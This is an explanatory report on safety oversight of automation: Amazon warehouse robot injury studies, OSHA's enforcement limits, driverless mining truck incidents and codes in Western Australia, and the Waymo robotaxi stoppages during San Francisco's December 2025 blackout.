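Having people on site did not keep the work going. The worker on standby could presumably still lift a box, but needed software to know which one. If a warehouse kept a local copy of its orders and stock locations, people could carry on by hand, though slowly, and someone would have to reconcile the records afterwards. People did at least notice the failure and describe it in public. At a lights-out site, the public would have had to learn of it from the company or its customers.

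### Injuries at robotic and conventional sites

The outage stopped work but apparently hurt nobody. Robots affect safety more on ordinary days, by changing what people do and how fast.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) makes the most careful comparison of injuries with and without robots, using annual records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Severe injuries, which caused someone to miss work, were 40 per cent less frequent with robots. Non-severe injuries, such as strains that led to lighter duties but no absence, were 77 per cent more frequent.

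Both results make sense if robots take over the heavy lifting and long walks and leave people with faster, more repetitive work. To check this explanation, the researchers looked at busy periods such as Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day sale, when sprains and strains rose more at robotic sites than at conventional ones, relative to injuries such as cuts and fractures. They also read thousands of workers' online posts. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), workers at robotic sites found the job less exhausting, but some had to pick items two to three times as fast as workers elsewhere.

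The two percentages do not show whether total injuries rose or fell, because that depends on how common each kind was initially. Suppose a conventional warehouse has four severe and four non-severe injuries a year for every 100 workers. Applying the percentages gives 2.4 severe and 7.1 non-severe, so the total rises from 8 to 9.5. If the warehouse instead started with six severe and two non-severe injuries, the total would fall to 7.1. The total falls only if severe injuries are initially at least about twice as common as non-severe ones. The study is also observational, since Amazon chose which warehouses received robots, and those sites may have differed in other ways.

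Other counts are less favourable to robots. In 2020 the investigative news organisation Reveal found that the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was 50 per cent higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses, Engadget reported. A union coalition's report, cited by OnLabor, put the 2019 rate at robotic sites at 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, more than 54 per cent above the rate at other Amazon sites.

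The disagreement is probably partly about what counts as a "serious" injury. Official US statistics often combine injuries that keep people off work with those that put them on lighter duties, and a count of "serious" injuries that does the same will include many that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. But this could explain the entire 50 per cent only if conventional sites had more than three non-severe injuries for each severe one. The simpler counts also compare whole groups of warehouses, so differences in size, age or type of goods may affect them.

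The studies and reports agree more closely about pace. Carrier Management (2020), summarising Reveal's work, reported picking targets of about 100 items an hour at conventional sites and up to 400 at robotic ones. Managers set these targets and can lower them even where robots bring shelves faster.

In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee, which Bernie Sanders then chaired, published an investigation of Amazon's warehouses. It described an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, that had linked the speed of work to injuries, and criticised Amazon for rejecting changes the study proposed. Amazon replied that the Senate report relied on outdated documents and unverifiable anecdotes, and that a later internal review had found Soteria's analysis unsound. An outside inspector would struggle to settle such a dispute without access to both internal studies and the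 data behind them.

### What OSHA can enforce

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in most of the United States, and some states run their own agencies. OSHA's *Robotics* states that the agency has no standards specific to the robotics industry. OSHA instead applies general rules, such as those on guarding dangerous machinery and cutting off a machine's power before repairs. These rules bind employers, whereas European law also places duties on the makers of machines.

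If no standard covers a hazard, OSHA can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2024), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, sets out four things that OSHA must prove:

- Employees were exposed to a hazard that the employer had not removed.
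- The hazard was a recognised one.
- It was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
- A feasible and useful way to correct it existed.

OSHA must issue any citation within six months of the violation. Injuries from repetitive work are particularly hard to address under this system. In November 2000 OSHA issued a standard for them, but Congress overturned it four months later. One OSHA manager told GAO that it is hard to propose a workable remedy when the hazard is the pace of work. Between fiscal years 2018 and 2023, OSHA cited warehouses and delivery companies for 2,506 violations, but only 11 concerned such hazards, and the employers contested all 11.

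An inspector who cannot prove all four elements can send a hazard alert letter, which recommends changes but does not require the employer to make them. According to Carrier Management, OSHA sent one in 2015 about physical stresses on workers at a robotic Amazon warehouse in New Jersey.

OSHA also has few inspectors. GAO reported an average of 878 in fiscal year 2023, for about 8 million workplaces. OSHA carried out 30,273 inspections in fiscal year 2025, and at that rate it would need more than 260 years to visit every workplace once. It therefore depends on information about which workplaces to inspect.

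### What would bring an inspector to a lights-out warehouse

Complaints, referrals, and deaths or catastrophes together prompted 45 per cent of OSHA inspections in 2025, according to the agency's published counts.

| Reason for the inspection | Number, fiscal year 2025 | Share | Likely source of information on a lights-out site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 6,664 | 22% | Visiting technicians or former staff |
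| Referral | 6,079 | 20% | Another agency, such as a fire service |
| Death or catastrophe | 909 | 3% | An accident to someone who had gone inside |
| Other unplanned reasons | 2,659 | 9% | Varies |
| Planned inspection programme | 13,962 | 46% | OSHA's choice of industries to inspect |

Suppose the brakes on 200 warehouse robots are wearing out faster than the builder expected, and the robots have started overrunning their stopping points by half a metre. In a staffed warehouse, a picker who had to jump aside could complain to OSHA the same day. At an unstaffed, or "lights-out", site, the robots might hit only racks and each other. A technician who came to replace a damaged rack could still complain, but would have to recognise the pattern during a short visit. The technician might also be reluctant to complain if they worked for a contractor that wanted to keep the customer.

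A referral requires someone from outside to see the problem. Firefighters attending a small fire might notice the damaged racks and alert OSHA, but without a fire or other emergency they would have little reason to enter. The worn brakes would lead to an accident investigation only after a robot had struck someone.

Planned inspections look more promising because they do not require a complaint. Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026* (2025) lists warehousing among the dangerous industries that OSHA intended to inspect more often. But OSHA gave warehouses this priority because so many of their workers were getting hurt. If automation replaces those workers, injuries will fall and OSHA will have less reason to continue the programme.

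The usual inspection methods would also work less well once the inspector was on site. GAO lists three: reading the employer's injury records, interviewing workers and walking around the site. A building without workers would have nearly blank injury records and almost nobody to interview. A walk around the floor might reveal the damaged racks, but the inspector would then need to show that the hazard endangered employees. Control Design's *Educating OSHA compliance officers on robot safety* includes employee exposure among the requirements for any OSHA citation, whether under a specific standard or the general duty clause.

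This limit is reasonable in a law that protects employees. A robot that crashes into another robot in an empty building is mainly the owner's problem. But some people will still go in, often at the most dangerous times. OSHA notes that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing and setup, when a worker may be within the machine's reach. Those are the jobs most likely to remain on a lights-out site. The limit also leaves out neighbours, such as the residents who had to leave their homes during the Ocado fire in Andover. Protecting people like them would fall mainly to fire and environmental authorities.

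### Refusing, reporting and keeping records

Workers can object to what an employer does as well as to broken machinery. If a manager tells a crew to block a fire exit with stock or leave an injury out of the records, the crew can refuse or tell an inspector. If robots replace the crew, the manager needs only the cooperation of whoever controls the fleet software.

Someone is more likely to report a wrongful order when more people see it. Suppose that each person who sees the order has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 87 per cent with 200 workers and 5 per cent with five technicians.

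Workers' silence can be correlated, though, like the failures of machines. If half of all sites are run by managers whose threats keep everyone quiet, the chance of a report from a randomly chosen site cannot exceed 50 per cent, however many people work there. GAO's survey suggests that fear stops some workers from reporting injuries. Sixty-two warehouse workers described 78 injuries, 21 of which they had not reported to their employer. They gave fear of retaliation as a reason in six of those cases and a belief that the employer would do nothing in nine. GAO recruited most respondents through advocacy groups, so these figures do not represent warehouse workers in general.

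The right to refuse is also too narrow to support the argument. The rule in the Whirlpool case covers only immediate danger to workers, so it does not give a picker a general right to refuse an order that harms customers or neighbours.

Supporters of automation can reply that good records would be more reliable than people who are inattentive or afraid of being fired. An outside auditor could examine every robot's movements for a whole year. Some of the data already exist. The DeepFleet models were trained on detailed records of where robots went, what they carried and how they delayed one another. Ocado's cameras let investigators time the start of the Andover fire to the minute, although an engineer had to discover the fire.

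The evidence for both positions is indirect. Complaints prompt more than a fifth of OSHA's inspections, and inspectors told GAO that interviews can uncover injuries missing from the employer's forms. This supports the claim that workers supply information that official records lack, but it does not show how many hazards workers miss. The Amazon and Ocado examples show that machines can produce detailed records, but each company collected the data for its own use. The examples therefore do not show that an outside auditor with such data would find more wrongdoing than workers do.

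Inspectors told GAO that entries in employers' injury logs often fail to explain what caused the injury. One inspector did not necessarily ask workers about strain from repetitive work if the log listed no such injuries, so interviews could miss injuries that the log had left out. Automatic records would avoid some of these omissions, but the technology that produces them can also be used to push people harder. Of the 54 warehouse workers who answered GAO's question about monitoring, 48 said that monitoring made it harder to work safely most or all of the time.

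A wrongful order can also look normal in a robot's records. Suppose an operator wants faster deliveries and cuts the minimum distance between its robots and technicians from two metres to one. Human drivers might refuse to pass so close to a colleague, but the robots would obey, and their logs would show thousands of passes that complied with the new limit. To find the change, an auditor would need both the movement logs and a history of the settings that shows who approved each change and why. OSHA inspections begin with injury forms, which contain none of this information.

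## Driverless mining trucks in Western Australia

OSHA has no standards specific to robots, but Western Australia's mining regulator has had a code of practice for driverless machines since 2015 and publishes summaries of incidents involving them. Most of those incidents involve haul trucks, which carry ore and waste rock around open-pit mines. A haul truck can crush a car, and driverless ones share roads with bulldozers, water carts and light vehicles that people drive.

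The first commercial fleets of driverless haul trucks date from 2008, in Chile and Australia, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study funded by the US government's institute for workplace safety research. The study cites the consultancy FutureBridge, which counted 1,070 of these trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. The world total had grown by 39 per cent in a year and was forecast to exceed 1,800 by the end of 2025. About 82 per cent of the trucks at Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in Western Australia were driverless by the time of the study.

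### How a driverless haulage system works

The system relies on a digital map of the mine's roads, junctions, loading areas and dumping points, which planners must update as the pit changes shape. Controllers and fleet software assign each truck a route on this map. The truck finds its position by satellite and uses sensors to detect obstacles, including lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A truck's permission line is the stretch of road that the system has cleared it to use.

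Crewed vehicles in the driverless area normally carry equipment that reports their position over the mine's wireless network. The system projects a safety zone around each crewed vehicle and makes a driverless truck brake if its path would cross the zone. A screen in the crewed vehicle shows the driver where the trucks are about to go. A vehicle without this equipment needs an escort vehicle that has it.

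A driverless truck that loses its wireless link stops. If another vehicle loses its link, the system can no longer track it, so the system stops nearby driverless trucks whose own links still work. To someone on the ground, the two kinds of stop can look the same.

All the trucks in a fleet share the same map, control program and network, so one network failure can stop many of them. Having trucks stop when they lose their connection is easier to justify in a mine, where the company controls who uses the roads, than on public streets like those where robotaxis stopped in Wuhan in March 2026.

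### The water cart collision of 2014

On 16 August 2014, a driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine collided with a water cart, which sprays roads to keep down dust. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control room operator had directed the truck during the night shift to turn right at a junction and loop round to a position under an excavator's bucket. The junction existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground.

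The water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know the truck would turn across the road, and tried to swerve when this became clear. The truck detected the water cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The water cart driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

A screen in the water cart showed the truck's planned path, but the driver was not fully aware of it, and no junction was visible on the road. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe later near misses in which the screen contributed to the problem. One driver was zooming out to find a truck's permission line when the truck's headlights turned towards him. Another misread a truck's location on the display at night, while a light tower shone into the windscreen. A third was looking at a screen between the front seats, outside the normal field of view.

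WorkSafe WA listed poor change management as a contributory cause, because the mine had released the new loop for use in the control system without marking it or telling people what it was for. Any truck sent to that excavator could have made the same turn. A human truck driver might have noticed that the junction had no signs and warned others by radio.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the regulator's database for January 2010 to May 2021 and found 61 incidents with automated equipment, 53 of them involving haul trucks. The most common type of incident involving driverless trucks was a crewed vehicle crossing a truck's permission line. This happened in 18 cases, seven of which ended in a collision.

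### The Fortescue collision of 2019

On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine reversed into a parked one. The regulator's summary of the incident is a single sentence. A newspaper report quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick adds that the driverless truck had stopped while reversing because it lost its wireless link. When the link returned, the truck's lidar detected the parked truck behind it, and it stayed still at first but then reversed into the parked truck.

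Fortescue's chief executive said the collision did not result from any failure of the autonomous system. Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree, arguing that there had clearly been some error involving communication between the truck and the control room. Both statements can be true only if the "autonomous system" excludes that communication, but a driverless truck cannot work without it, and the rest of the fleet uses the same network.

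The public account does not give the reason the truck moved after detecting an obstacle. Operators of other mines therefore cannot tell whether their own trucks could do the same, just as outsiders could not tell why Ocado's robots collided at Erith. The danger was greater at the mine because there might have been people in the next vehicle behind a reversing truck.

### The near miss of December 2019

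On 29 December 2019 two driverless trucks drove off as workers were about to board them. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), which the state's mining department published 17 months later, gives enough detail to reconstruct the sequence:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and several vehicles in the area lost their links.
2. Two driverless trucks stopped. Their own links still worked, but the system was holding them because of a safety zone around vehicles it had lost.
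3. Staff believed that these trucks had also lost their links and could not restart by themselves. Two operators went to drive them away manually.
4. Staff received instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area.
5. While the operators were moving to board, someone deactivated the last vehicle that had lost its link. This removed the safety zone, and the two trucks resumed their last command.
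6. The trucks gave two blasts of the horn and moved forward. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The trucks were in "exception" mode, a temporary hold that ends when its cause disappears. They should have been in "suspended" mode before anyone approached. Lights on each truck showed its mode, but the operators did not notice them. DMIRS also found that staff did not clearly understand how the trucks would behave in each mode, and that earlier communication problems may have made them less alert to the danger. The next stopped truck will look the same to a crew that has already recovered dozens that really had lost their links.

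The regulator repeated the mistake in its first summary of the incident, which said that the two trucks had lost communication. The later investigation established that they had not.

The failure of one trailer cut off several vehicles. The system then stopped two trucks that were working properly, because it was designed to hold trucks near a vehicle it could not locate. This stoppage was a safety feature, and the danger came when staff ended it unknowingly. Deactivating one vehicle released both trucks at once, so a single decision put two people in danger.

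The trucks worked as designed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite this near miss as an example of why looking for broken parts is not enough to find the risks in such a system. They suggest also studying how people and machines affect each other when everything works. They also list a collision on a ramp in October 2018, when a worker manually restarted a stopped truck and drove it into the path of a passing driverless truck. The restarted truck had not yet begun broadcasting its position, and nothing warned the driver of this.

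DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable from the ground. It also asked mines to assess the risks before letting staff override safety controls, to build robust networks, and to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control so that nobody has to board them. Maintenance workers commonly padlock a machine's power source and then test that the machine will not start. A similar lock that only the boarding worker could release would protect that worker even if everyone else had misunderstood the truck's mode.

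### Pascoe's study

The most detailed research on how driverless trucks change the risks at a mine is Todd Pascoe's doctoral thesis at Curtin University, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020). It examined the causes of recorded incidents and compared them with the experiences of mineworkers who dealt with the system. A Curtin article, *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023), draws on face-to-face interviews with 25 employees at a mine in Western Australia about how their jobs had changed and what work the automated system left to them.

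Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, analysed 998 incidents at one mine that opened in 2013. The most frequent hazard for crewed trucks was a lack of driver awareness, while for driverless trucks it was the condition of the road, including objects on it. They concluded that automation had changed the mine's risks rather than eliminated them.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that slides on wet roads made up 27 per cent of the driverless truck incidents that Pascoe's analysis found at Jimblebar. Drivers can see rain, slow down and warn each other over the radio. A driverless truck cannot see that a road is wet, so it depends on its traction control and on someone adding a lower speed limit to the map. Each driver on a crewed site decides separately when to slow down, but if the person responsible for a driverless fleet's map reacts too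 late, every truck on that road may be going too fast.

The regulator's database contains ten such slides. In July 2017 an empty truck lost its grip at 47 km/h on a curved ramp that someone had probably overwatered, and stopped against the earth bank at the side. Engineers concluded from its data that the truck had operated as designed. In March 2019, after heavy rain, an empty truck slid into the path of a loaded one, and the two collided. Both trucks were driverless, so nobody was at risk.

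Some of the mine's incidents happened because the trucks could not tell harmless objects from dangerous ones. They braked suddenly for tumbleweed, and several slid out of their lanes. Trucks also stopped at once when they lost the network, which often took them out of their lanes too. Stopping when the connection drops is therefore not always safe, even before anyone approaches the truck.

Bulldozers and other machines that clean up around the excavators had the most incidents. The system can move a truck's lane from one side of an excavator to the other, so a bulldozer driver who is not watching the screen may find a truck approaching from an unexpected direction. Light vehicle drivers sometimes forgot to lock a work area on the map, and trucks drove in.

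### Are driverless trucks safer than crewed ones?

The published figures favour driverless trucks, but by very different margins:

| Comparison | Result | Origin of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Tinto, collision near misses per million truck hours | 0.27 at driverless sites, 2.76 at crewed sites | Supplied by Rio Tinto |
| BHP, collision incidents at Jimblebar | 75 per cent fewer than at its mines without driverless trucks | Stated by BHP |
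| Pascoe and colleagues, all truck incidents per million hours, financial years 2014 to 2018 | 866 for driverless trucks, 968 for crewed trucks | Incidents recorded at one mine |
| Haight and Burgess-Limerick, all truck incidents per million hours at Jimblebar | 590 at the start, 51 in financial year 2018 | BHP's incident records, through Pascoe's analysis |

All of these depend on what mining companies record, and none is an injury rate. The regulator's database covers many mines, but it contains only the incidents the mines reported and omits the hours the trucks drove. Public data from other countries are even scarcer. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 injuries and near misses at US mines from 2010 to 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment.

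Rio Tinto's figures imply that a fleet of 300 trucks, each working 6,000 hours a year, would have about five near misses a year with drivers and one every two years without. But most of its driverless sites are in Australia, and they may differ from its other sites in ways that affect safety. According to Western Australia's 2015 code of practice, automation suits mines that move large volumes continuously and is harder where ore bodies are complicated. If companies automated the simpler mines first, some of the difference in near misses is due to the mines rather than to automation.

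The last two rows of the table appear to use the same records, but they are hard to reconcile. Pascoe and colleagues found a rate only 11 per cent lower for driverless trucks, while Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that the overall rate fell by more than 90 per cent over the period, from 590 to 51. If Pascoe and colleagues' averages of 866 and 968 cover all hours driven, the overall rate must have risen to at least 866 in some year before falling.

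A possible explanation is that the averages give each year equal weight. Suppose driverless trucks had 5 incidents in their first 1,000 hours and 40 in the next million. The rates for the two periods are 5,000 and 40 per million hours. Their simple average is 2,520, but the rate over all the hours is about 45. Until someone publishes the yearly counts and hours, neither the 11 per cent nor the 90 per cent is a safe basis for a general claim. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) repeats the larger figure without adding independent evidence.

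Differences in reporting could make the true advantage larger than the near-miss figures indicate. In January 2018 a light vehicle drove through a junction less than ten metres in front of a driverless truck that had braked for it. The driver did not stop or report it, and the mine learned of it from the truck's recordings. A near miss like this between two crewed vehicles might never have been recorded. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, a habit that would be dangerous on a wet road.

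People also caught faults that the machines missed. In May 2018 an automated drill rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working, because someone had entered the wrong boundary in the control system. Workers saw it behind a crewed drill and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres away. The drill was inside its boundary on the map, so its position would have looked normal in the system.

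A low average rate is also weak evidence that the machines don't share a rare fault. One mine checked for such a fault in October 2018, after an automated drill rig hit a parked light vehicle. It took the rest of its autonomous fleet out of service while it tested the machines' hazard detection.

### The 2015 code of practice

The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) came from a working group of mine operators, equipment makers and the regulator. It uses "must" or "requires" for legal requirements and "should" for recommendations. A company can use another method that is at least as safe, but a court may treat the code as evidence of what the company could reasonably have done.

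The code lists several hazards that match the incidents above. One is the failure to turn a "virtual intersection" into an actual one on the ground, which happened at Jimblebar a year before the code was published. The code also lists restarting a vehicle remotely without knowing what is around it, and going to check a machine that has failed. Both were part of the near miss of December 2019, four years after publication.

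The code divides responsibility between system builders and operators. Builders should check that the parts of the system are compatible, specify how it will perform, arrange tests, and tell the operator which risks remain. Operators should assess the site, use the system within its specifications, write safe procedures, train staff, and investigate incidents. A mine that develops its own system counts as the builder.

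This division is least clear for the wireless network. The builder sets the requirements for the communications equipment, and the operator audits whatever the site supplies, including radios and servers. If a trailer fails without adequate backup, each can argue that the other should have foreseen it. In its report, DMIRS listed the network's limited redundancy as a contributory cause of the near miss, but did not allocate blame between builder and operator or mention a penalty.

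Under the code, a company had to submit a project management plan to the regulator before opening a mine with driverless machines. Adding them to an existing mine counted as a substantial change and called for an addendum to the plan. The plan covered the system's backups, how it would fail safely, how people would work near the machines, and how the company would investigate failures. The main check therefore came before work began, and a single mistake in the plan could affect the whole fleet.

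Systems change after approval, so the code recommends approving each change in advance and testing the system afterwards. It also recommends that operators restrict who can alter settings and keep a log of changes to the software, the settings and working practices. An auditor of the invented warehouse would have needed such a log. However, the code leaves the log with the company and does not specifically recommend a staged rollout for software updates.

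To keep people and machines apart, the code recommends controlled entry points and suggests separate roads for crewed light vehicles. Workers must pass a documented competence assessment, and mines must retrain them if the system changes. They should also know how to recognise a machine that is not behaving as intended. Someone on the autonomous mining team should brief even emergency crews before they enter the driverless area, and the crews may need an escort.

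The incident-reporting rules focused on unwanted movement. Mines had to report a machine that hit something, failed to stop or moved without a command. They might also have to report a near miss, but not a machine that failed to start. The code's examples do not mention a truck that stops because it has lost its link, although a manager could report any incident that might lead to harm. Repeated network stoppages could therefore go unreported, even though DMIRS later suspected that such problems had made workers careless about stopped trucks.

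The code does not apply to remote operations centres, where staff may supervise machines from another city. Companies following the code should describe the central control room in their plan, but it has no guidance on how many machines one person should supervise or what should happen if dozens stop together. A network failure could leave staff in such a centre with many machines needing attention at once.

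An accident in New South Wales in May 2019 shows how easily a supervisor can be overloaded. A trainee at a remote station was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers at the Wilpinjong coal mine. While the trainee was looking for a fault in one of them, another reversed into an occupied excavator and kept pushing for about 14 seconds, until the control system registered a fault and the bulldozer stopped. The excavator driver was unhurt. The trainee's display showed the second bulldozer only in small pictures at the side.

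### Which duties remain under the later laws

The 2015 code is based on the Mines Safety and Inspection Act of 1994. Mines in Western Australia now come under the Work Health and Safety Act 2020 and regulations from 2022. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026) is an approved code under the newer Act and covers driverless trucks. Its section on autonomous systems includes haul trucks, water carts and light vehicles, and the code recommends that each mine's traffic plan deal with autonomous vehicles. MAPAC (2026), the state's advisory committee on mining and petroleum safety, had the draft's scope widened from haul roads to all roads on mines.

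The general duties in the 2015 code have counterparts in the newer law, as the 2026 code describes it:

| Subject | Duty under the newer law |
|---|---|
| System builders | Designers, manufacturers, importers, suppliers and installers have safety duties. A mine that modifies a machine takes on the designer's duties for that modification. |
| System operators | The mine operator must keep people safe as far as is reasonably practicable, and must have a plan for the hazards of mine roads. |
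| Project approval | A company that automates must make its case to the regulator through a "high-risk mining activity notification". |
| Change management | The mine must have a process for managing changes to traffic. |
| Separation | Controls must eliminate or reduce encounters between different vehicles, and between vehicles and pedestrians. |
| Competence | The mine must verify that workers are competent and keep training records for at least two years after they leave. |
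| Incident reporting | The mine operator must have procedures for reporting and investigating incidents. |

The passage on the decision to automate is almost the same in both codes, but the newer one refers to the notification instead of the project management plan. The change of name alone does not establish how far the regulator can delay or refuse a project.

The status of the 2015 code's more detailed advice is less certain. In February 2025, WorkSafe WA's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, its web page for the code, still described the code in terms of the 1994 Act. According to ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, a page on a government website for businesses, following the code will help companies meet their duties under the newer laws. The state's chief inspector of mines, Martin Ralph, told Australia's Mining Monthly that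 the regulator was reviewing the code to align it with those laws and with changes in technology.

Some rules in the 2026 code still assume that someone is in the cab. One recommends that a competent operator always be in control of a vehicle while its engine is running, which a driverless truck cannot literally satisfy. Other rules are useful for both driverless and crewed trucks. Water carts should spray roads in patches rather than soak them, especially on slopes and at junctions. Before driving forward, a vehicle should sound its horn twice and wait five seconds, which would give someone standing beside it a little time to get clear.

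The newer Act also covers more than the 2015 code did. The mine operator's duty applies to risks from any work that forms part of its business, which is broad enough to include the decisions of a controller in a distant operations centre. But this general duty does not specify how the controller should make sure nobody is beside a truck before removing the safety zone keeping it still.

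## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and a few dozen remote assistants fell behind on requests from Waymo's driverless taxis. Many of the taxis stopped at junctions and waited for an answer. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is both the system builder and the system operator. The problem was larger than at the Wilpinjong mine, where a trainee lost track of one bulldozer out of three. Unlike mining trucks, the taxis also shared the road with ambulances, buses and members of the public.

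### From the substation fire to the suspension

A significant outage began at the electricity company PG&E at 1:09 pm, according to Smart Cities Dive. It peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of those in the city, had no power. PG&E blamed a fire at a substation. Firefighters received the call at 2:18 pm and arrived two minutes later, but a Waymo car was blocking traffic and they had to move it to make room for other crews. The firefighters' times come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

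Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. Sometimes a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can safely proceed, and waits for a reply. In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) said that replies are usually prompt and that the cars had no notable trouble with dark lights during the first hours of the outage. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

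At about 3 pm Waymo began calling cars back because some of its facilities had lost power. An hour later it told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city.

At about 5 pm, the requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and the assistants took longer to reply. Dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near Natoma Street at 5:14 pm, but a stopped Waymo car blocked its way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when someone would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

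At 5:32 pm firefighters set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue. The city sent messages to driverless car companies at 5:32 and 5:37 asking them to avoid the area, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the fire crews. A dispatcher who called the hotline at 5:43 was on hold ten minutes later. At 5:46 Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), a reprint of a Chronicle article. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

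The suspension stopped new trips, but the cars already on the road still had to park or get back to a depot. The city received the most reports of obstruction between 6 and 8 pm. Stopped Waymo cars blocked buses or trams in at least seven places and delayed one by 41 minutes. At 8:24 pm Mawakana told the mayor that the locations he had reported were clear, and that all cars had pulled over or were on their way back. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

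City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The dispatchers also had about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual to answer. They had run into the same problem on 8 June 2025, when five calls brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text. Waymo therefore had at least one earlier warning that the hotline could fail.

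People outside Waymo noticed many of the problems. SFMTA counted 42 separate incidents that day, 32 of them from calls to 311, the city's non-emergency number. The previous Saturday had six incidents. Waymo added an automatic alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark traffic lights only after the blackout.

### How many cars were stranded

Published counts of the stranded robotaxis range from dozens to more than 1,500. The highest comes from the county's transport authority, SFCTA, in its summary of a public hearing in March 2026. But Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area, so the figure must refer to stops rather than cars.

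| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Cars that drove in the outage area at any time between noon and 11 pm | Waymo |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more in that area, including repeated stops by one car | Waymo |
| 63 | Cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand | SFCTA |
| 42 | Separate incidents that the public or city staff reported | SFMTA |

The first two figures give an average of about 1.9 long stops per car. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 ended in manual retrieval, which matches the figure from the hearing. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* describes the 63 as cars stopped in intersections, but some of the cars Waymo retrieved were parked out of the way.

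The 1,593 stops include ordinary delays in heavy traffic, so the count overstates the trouble at dark traffic lights. It also excludes stops shorter than two minutes, as the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) objected. The alliance, whose members compete with Waymo, listed what the company had still not disclosed, including the number of requests, the response times and the longest stop. Nobody outside Waymo can therefore say how many cars were stopped at the worst moment.

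### Lost mobile service and the backlog

Early reports blamed the mobile network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) described the danger of robotaxis losing contact with their remote staff, and CBS News later said that the cars lost communication when 5G service failed. In its January filing, Waymo attributed the delays only to the number of requests. But a spokesperson had said in December that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" delayed some confirmations, according to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*

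The two explanations are compatible. If a poor connection makes each request take longer, each assistant can handle fewer per hour, and the backlog grows.

The backlog was probably the main problem, because nearly all the long stops ended with the car driving on. Cars that had lost contact completely would have stayed where they were until the network recovered or someone fetched them. The requests also surged about two hours after the power cut had peaked, but this is weaker evidence because mobile masts often have batteries that could have run down by then.

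### The arithmetic of a demand surge

At the March hearing, Waymo said about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, CBS News reported. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, according to a Reuters article in the Cyprus Mail. Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help or how long each request takes, so all the times in this example are invented.

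Suppose each car drives for an hour between requests, and each request takes an assistant one minute. A car then makes a request every 61 minutes, so 2,500 cars make about 41 requests a minute. Seventy assistants can answer 70 a minute, so hardly any car has to wait.

Now suppose the traffic lights fail in one city, and each of the 800 cars there drives for only four minutes between requests. If the assistants answered every request immediately, each car would send one every five minutes. That would be 160 requests a minute, but the assistants can still answer only 70.

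The queue does not grow forever, because a waiting car makes no new requests. It settles when the 800 cars together make 70 requests a minute, or one per car every 11.4 minutes. Each car spends four of those minutes driving and one getting its answer. It waits for the rest:

waiting time = 800 / 70 − 4 − 1 ≈ 6.4 minutes

At any moment, about 280 cars are driving, 70 are getting an answer and 450 are stopped in the street waiting for one. The queue nears this length in about 15 minutes.

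The calculation leaves out requests from other cities. If the other 1,700 cars each still drive for an hour between requests and all cars share one queue, the wait rises to about 12 minutes everywhere, so a power cut in San Francisco would leave a taxi in Phoenix stuck. If poor mobile service instead makes each San Francisco request take two minutes, the wait there is about 17 minutes even without requests from other cities.

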